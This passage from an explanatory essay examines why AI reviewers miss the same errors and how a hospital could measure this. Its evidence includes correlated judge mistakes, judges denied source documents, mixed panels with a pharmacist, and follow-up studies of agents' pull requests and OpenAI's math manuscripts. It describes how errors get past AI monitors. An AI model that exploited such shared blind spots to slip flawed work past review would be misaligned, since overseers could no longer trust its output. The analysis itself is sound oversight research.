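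Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The nine judges were all released in 2024, so the exact correlations may not apply to current models. But if the trend has continued, hospitals will find it harder to get an independent second opinion from AI as models improve.

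Some evidence suggests that models grade their own work less accurately than work from another model family. A proof grader that ran on o3 made more errors on o3's proofs than on Gemini's. But those errors included unfairly low marks, and the comparison used only one grader. To isolate the effect of family, researchers need graders from both families to check both sets of proofs.

### When every reviewer lacks the same evidence

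Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common except what they are shown. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), someone asked a chatbot how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot answered that its sources didn't give a cost. An AI judge that saw only the answer approved it three times out of three. When the judge also saw the sources, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

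The researchers tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but did hardly any better without the documents.

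The benefit of adding the source depended on where the evidence of an error was. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by whether a reader could detect them from the output alone. Adding the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points where all the evidence was outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points where all the evidence was inside, mostly because of two sets of translations out of English. They suggest that seeing the English original made the judge concentrate on whether the translation, in a language it reads less well, kept the meaning.

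Some of these figures depend on how the researchers decided whether a judge's complaint matched a known error. On one set of 562 errors, when a small AI model did the matching, the judge found 40% more errors with the source than without it. A stricter method, which compared quoted text, showed no significant difference, partly because the judge got credit for quoting a faulty passage without explaining the fault. The balanced-accuracy results don't have this problem, since the judge only had to label each claim.

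Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. On news summaries, a judge that hadn't seen the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer wrong sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. The hospital should therefore record both missed errors and false alarms when it tests what reviewers need to see.

Giving a judge more material doesn't always help. When the judge saw a correct human-written summary as well as the article, its false alarms rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it objected to true statements that the human-written one had left out. But on questions with a single right answer, seeing that answer helped.

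Adding AI reviewers from other companies may therefore do little for the hospital if all of them see only the plan. An error that contradicts the old system's manual could get past all of them, and capture-recapture couldn't reveal it because it would be on none of their lists. Showing one reviewer the relevant pages of the manual might help more than adding five reviewers. Kumar and colleagues found that, on one set of answers, checking against the most relevant 11% of the source caught 98% as many errors as checking against the whole source, though with somewhat more false alarms.

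### From similar answers to missed errors

When two models often give the same wrong answers, that is a reason to suspect that each will overlook the other's errors, but it isn't proof, because answering a question and checking an answer are different tasks. A reviewer who couldn't have written a correct plan may still find the fault in a bad one by running it on copies of the records, and a reviewer who could have written one may miss the fault by trusting a confident explanation or skipping the faulty step.

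Suppose two AI reviewers would each make 8 of the planner's 10 errors if they wrote the plans themselves. One runs every plan and catches 7 of the 10, while the other only reads them and catches 2. Their error consistency with the planner can be the same, even though they miss 30% and 80% of its errors. Similarity scores like this are still useful for a first selection of reviewers, because the hospital can calculate them from existing test results without running any reviews.

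To measure the effect directly, the hospital needs wrong plans from at least two planners and reviewers from both planners' families. It can give the planners old migrations with known results, collect the plans that fail, and mix them with sound plans. Each reviewer then judges every plan separately without being told who wrote it. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Share of errors missed | Planner A's errors | Planner B's errors |
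|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from A's family | 60% | 40% |
| Reviewer from B's family | 45% | 50% |

On average, reviewers miss 55% of errors from their own family and 42.5% from the other, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. This comparison accounts for differences in how hard each planner's errors are to catch and how lenient each reviewer is, because each planner and each reviewer counts once in both averages. The hospital would also need to compare how many sound plans each reviewer rejects from each family.

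The hospital still has to measure clustering against reference errors, because clustering isn't the same as the difference between families. If the reviewer from A's family misses 35% of the engineers' errors, A's excess miss rate with that reviewer is 25 points.

### Choosing a mixed panel

A panel that rejects a plan whenever any member objects misses only the errors that all its members miss. As with repeated checks by one procedure, a second reviewer adds little if the two miss the same errors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 40 of the planner's 100 errors, and the hospital can add one of three others:

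| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 40 | 16 | 38 |
| Another company's model | 35 | 14 | 28 |
| Pharmacist | 50 | 20 | 12 |

The pharmacist is the worst of the three reviewers alone but the best addition, because the AI reviewer catches most of the errors the pharmacist misses. These numbers are invented, and a real pharmacist might miss more of the same errors as the model. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image-recognition systems trained on more data made mistakes more like people's, so the hospital should measure the overlap again when it changes models.

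Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms hiring for the same job from the same pool of applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants and interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure shared mistakes alone, but the models' rankings were evidently far from independent.

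Different reviewers also tend to raise different false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 5 of 90 sound plans, and either one's objection is enough to reject a plan. Together they will reject 5 sound plans if they object to the same ones, and 10 if they object to different ones. The hospital has to weigh the extra redrafts against the errors caught.

A majority vote reduces false alarms but can overrule a specialist who has caught an error. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 80% of dose errors and the pharmacist misses 10%, all independently. If any one reviewer can reject a plan, about 6% of dose errors get through. If rejecting a plan takes two of the three, 67% get through, because the two models usually outvote the pharmacist. The hospital could keep the majority rule for most steps and let the pharmacist alone reject any plan that changes a dose.

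## Errors found after approval in real use

A panel can't catch an error in a blind spot that all its members share. Such an error may still come to light once the hospital carries out the plan, as the missing orders did at the veterans' hospital. The hospital can therefore follow every approved plan for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count how many turn out to be wrong. To look for clustering, it does the same for engineers' plans that passed the same review. The count depends on two things:

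> share of approved plans found wrong = share of approved plans that are wrong × share of those errors that come to light

To calculate a miss rate, the hospital also needs to know how many errors reviewers caught. In the first example, reviewers caught 2 of B's 10 errors and approved the other 8. If the hospital later finds all 8, it can calculate the true miss rate of 80%. If it finds only 4, it will calculate 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%.

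### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep good records of errors found after approval. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, and the project merges it if someone accepts it. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In April 2026, active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label. The share of pull requests merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers consider both rates roughly flat.

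Review changed much more. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

He and colleagues interpret the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reasonable, since a large increase in errors that immediately broke the software would probably have led to more reverts. But the miss rate could still have risen, because people with twice as much to review may also have less time to notice errors afterwards. If reviewers let through twice as many errors per change and their colleagues later noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same.

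A flat revert rate also means more reverts in total when output grows. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, so if 2% are reverts throughout, 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests become 62 in 3,100. Growth can also hide a rise in the rate, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If output grows by 10% a month and reverts come two months after the changes, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.7%.

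The revert rate in this study is the share of pull requests that are themselves reverts, not the share that were later reverted. He and colleagues found that pull requests with the AI label were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't show whether the company undid AI-written changes more often than human-written ones.

The evidence from bug fixes is mixed. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than a new feature. That test excludes fixes by anyone else.

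### Later fixes to agents' and people's code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared agents' and people's merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. For each one, they looked for a later pull request, merged within 30 days, that carried a "fix" tag and changed at least one of the same files. They found such a candidate fix for 20.9% of the agents' pull requests and 14.7% of people's.

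Many candidate fixes had nothing to do with the earlier change, so two researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand and an AI model classified the rest. One researcher rechecked 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes and found that 54 were, with equal accuracy for agents' and people's work. By this stricter measure, 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

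This is better evidence than the company's revert rate because it links each fix to the change that needed it. It suggests that more errors were found per merged change in agents' work than in people's, but the researchers matched the two groups only by repository and period, not by size. Larger changes can contain more errors, and the size difference varies between datasets. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were smaller than people's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers files that configure servers, found that agents' pull requests were more than three times as long as people's.

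The same agent also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. Developers with an agent at hand may fix small faults they would otherwise have left alone, which would raise the fix rate for agents' code even if its errors were no different from those in human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite Rahman and Shihab, who found that people changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the changes corrected something. Counting all later changes, rather than only fixes, would therefore have made the agents look better.

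### Whether both groups passed the same review

The comparison measures clustering only if both groups faced the same reviewers under the same conditions, and in open-source projects they often don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests from the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects then merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones, so the difference between the groups arises almost entirely before approval.

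A change can also be merged without review. In the airbyte project, someone other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, yet 152 were merged, mostly by their own authors. A study of merged work there would compare agents' changes, many of which had passed review, with human changes that mostly hadn't.

Among reviewed pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), people were the only reviewers for 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by humans. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that work from four of five agents drew more comments than human work. This may reflect closer scrutiny, though some of those comments are probably not criticism. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human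 work.

The direction of the bias depends on when the extra scrutiny happens. If reviewers check AI work more carefully before approving it, fewer errors get through. If users check it more carefully afterwards, they find more of the remaining errors, and the AI system appears worse even though its errors were no more common.

Developers also choose which jobs to give to agents. In the study of server configuration, projects merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9% of pull requests from people. After the researchers adjusted for size, month and type of tool, and compared work within the same repository, the undisclosed agent work was 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's work. The difference reversed because the two groups came from different projects.

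Of the agents' pull requests, 10,779 disclosed an agent and 27,842 did not. A study that relied on disclosure would have counted the undisclosed ones with the 199,343 human pull requests, so 12% of its "human" group would have been agents' work.

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by assigning each task at random to the planner or an engineer, giving all the plans the same format, and hiding the author's identity from reviewers and from the staff who carry out the plans.

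### The 722 manuscripts

One planner's mathematical results can be compared by whether a computer can check their proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of related results. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

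A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and said that some of the corrections addressed faults that had invalidated a paper's conclusions.

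The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, and withdrawals and revisions together are 2.4%. These percentages are poor estimates of how many manuscripts are wrong, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake and few people know enough to check any one result. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, another mathematician, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

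The figures also don't describe the model's errors in general. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

Using the Lean proofs as a comparison would require counting corrections separately for results with and without them, but the two groups would differ in more than whether Lean had checked them. Some kinds of mathematics are easier to write in Lean, and readers looking for errors will probably start with the manuscripts that lack a formal proof. The groups also overlap, because a manuscript can have Lean proofs for only part of its content. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the release, lists Lean files for four of the nine manuscripts in one family and says they cover supporting lemmas rather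 than the main result.

### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Someone still has to check that a formal statement means what it should. For example, there is no accepted proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If someone wrote this claim in Lean but forgot to require that the second number in each pair be prime, it would mean only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this weaker statement, and a careless reader might think the original problem had been solved.

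*LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives a real example from OpenAI's release. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, lines and triangles. The Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

A sound formal proof can also leave the written proof unchecked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the formal check supports the result but not the written proof.

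Checking the statement can take much less work than checking the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* describes a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 pieces of formal mathematics. A tool selected 14 of them for people to compare with the intended meaning. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents another tool, LeanTrail, which reports separately whether each proof is complete and whether its statement matches the paper's. A Lean proof therefore leaves reviewers with less to check, but a blind spot in the part they still review can undo the benefit of the formal check.

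### Fewer errors or better-hidden ones

Suppose the hospital approves 1,000 plans by its engineers and 1,000 by its planner. Within 90 days, it reverts 20 of the engineers' plans and 10 of the planner's. Either of these explanations for the planner's lower rate would fit:

| Per 1,000 approved plans | Wrong | Share of errors found in 90 days | Reverted | Still wrong after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
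| Engineers | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Planner makes fewer errors | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Planner's errors are better hidden | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

The third row is especially worrying when errors cluster, because the staff who use the new system may have the same blind spots as the reviewers. The hospital can have stronger experts recheck 100 of the planner's unreverted plans to tell the explanations apart. The experts should find about 1 wrong plan if the planner makes fewer errors, and about 9 if its errors are better hidden.

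Following the plans for longer also helps, if the errors eventually show. In the study of follow-up fixes, the researchers counted fixes for only 30 days, and half of those came in the first week. They also had to leave out 67 of the 130 pull requests by the agent Claude Code because these were too recent to follow for that long. A hospital that replaces its planner every few months will face the same problem, and its most complete records will be of a planner it no longer uses.

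Some errors are never found. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, who used automatic checks to identify problems that agents had added to code and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version. Many of these may be harmless, but a problem could remain without anyone noticing it.

Other errors are fixed without being recorded. A nurse may correct a wrong dose by hand, or a programmer may rewrite faulty code while adding a feature. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that they miss fixes made in other files or under another label. They applied the same rules to agents' and human work, which protects the comparison only if people repair both in similar ways. If engineers fix their own plans without reporting the faults but report faults in the planner's, the planner will look worse than it is.

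A plan can still be wrong after a recorded repair. Liu describes an AI-written proof in which the checking tool OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. The hospital should therefore start a new 90-day count whenever it changes a plan.

### Plans that suit this evidence

Counting later errors works best for plans that the hospital carries out often, can reverse easily and can judge quickly. For example, a wrong appointment reminder usually shows up within days, and staff can send a correction. Even then, the hospital would have to follow about 2,300 approved plans from each source to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate of discovered errors from a 2% rate.

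The method is much less useful for moving intensive care records. If the hospital has done 20 such migrations without a known failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. An error in the dose of a rarely used drug might take years to appear, and by then the old records could be gone. Much of the safety research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss has the same difficulty, since a mistaken conclusion that an AI model is safe may be discovered only after the model has done harm.

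The hospital can sometimes change a plan to make this evidence more useful. It could move one ward at a time, so that an error on the first ward harms fewer patients, and keep the old system available for 90 days, so that staff can still restore what was lost. If it can't change the plan this way, it has to find the errors before approval.
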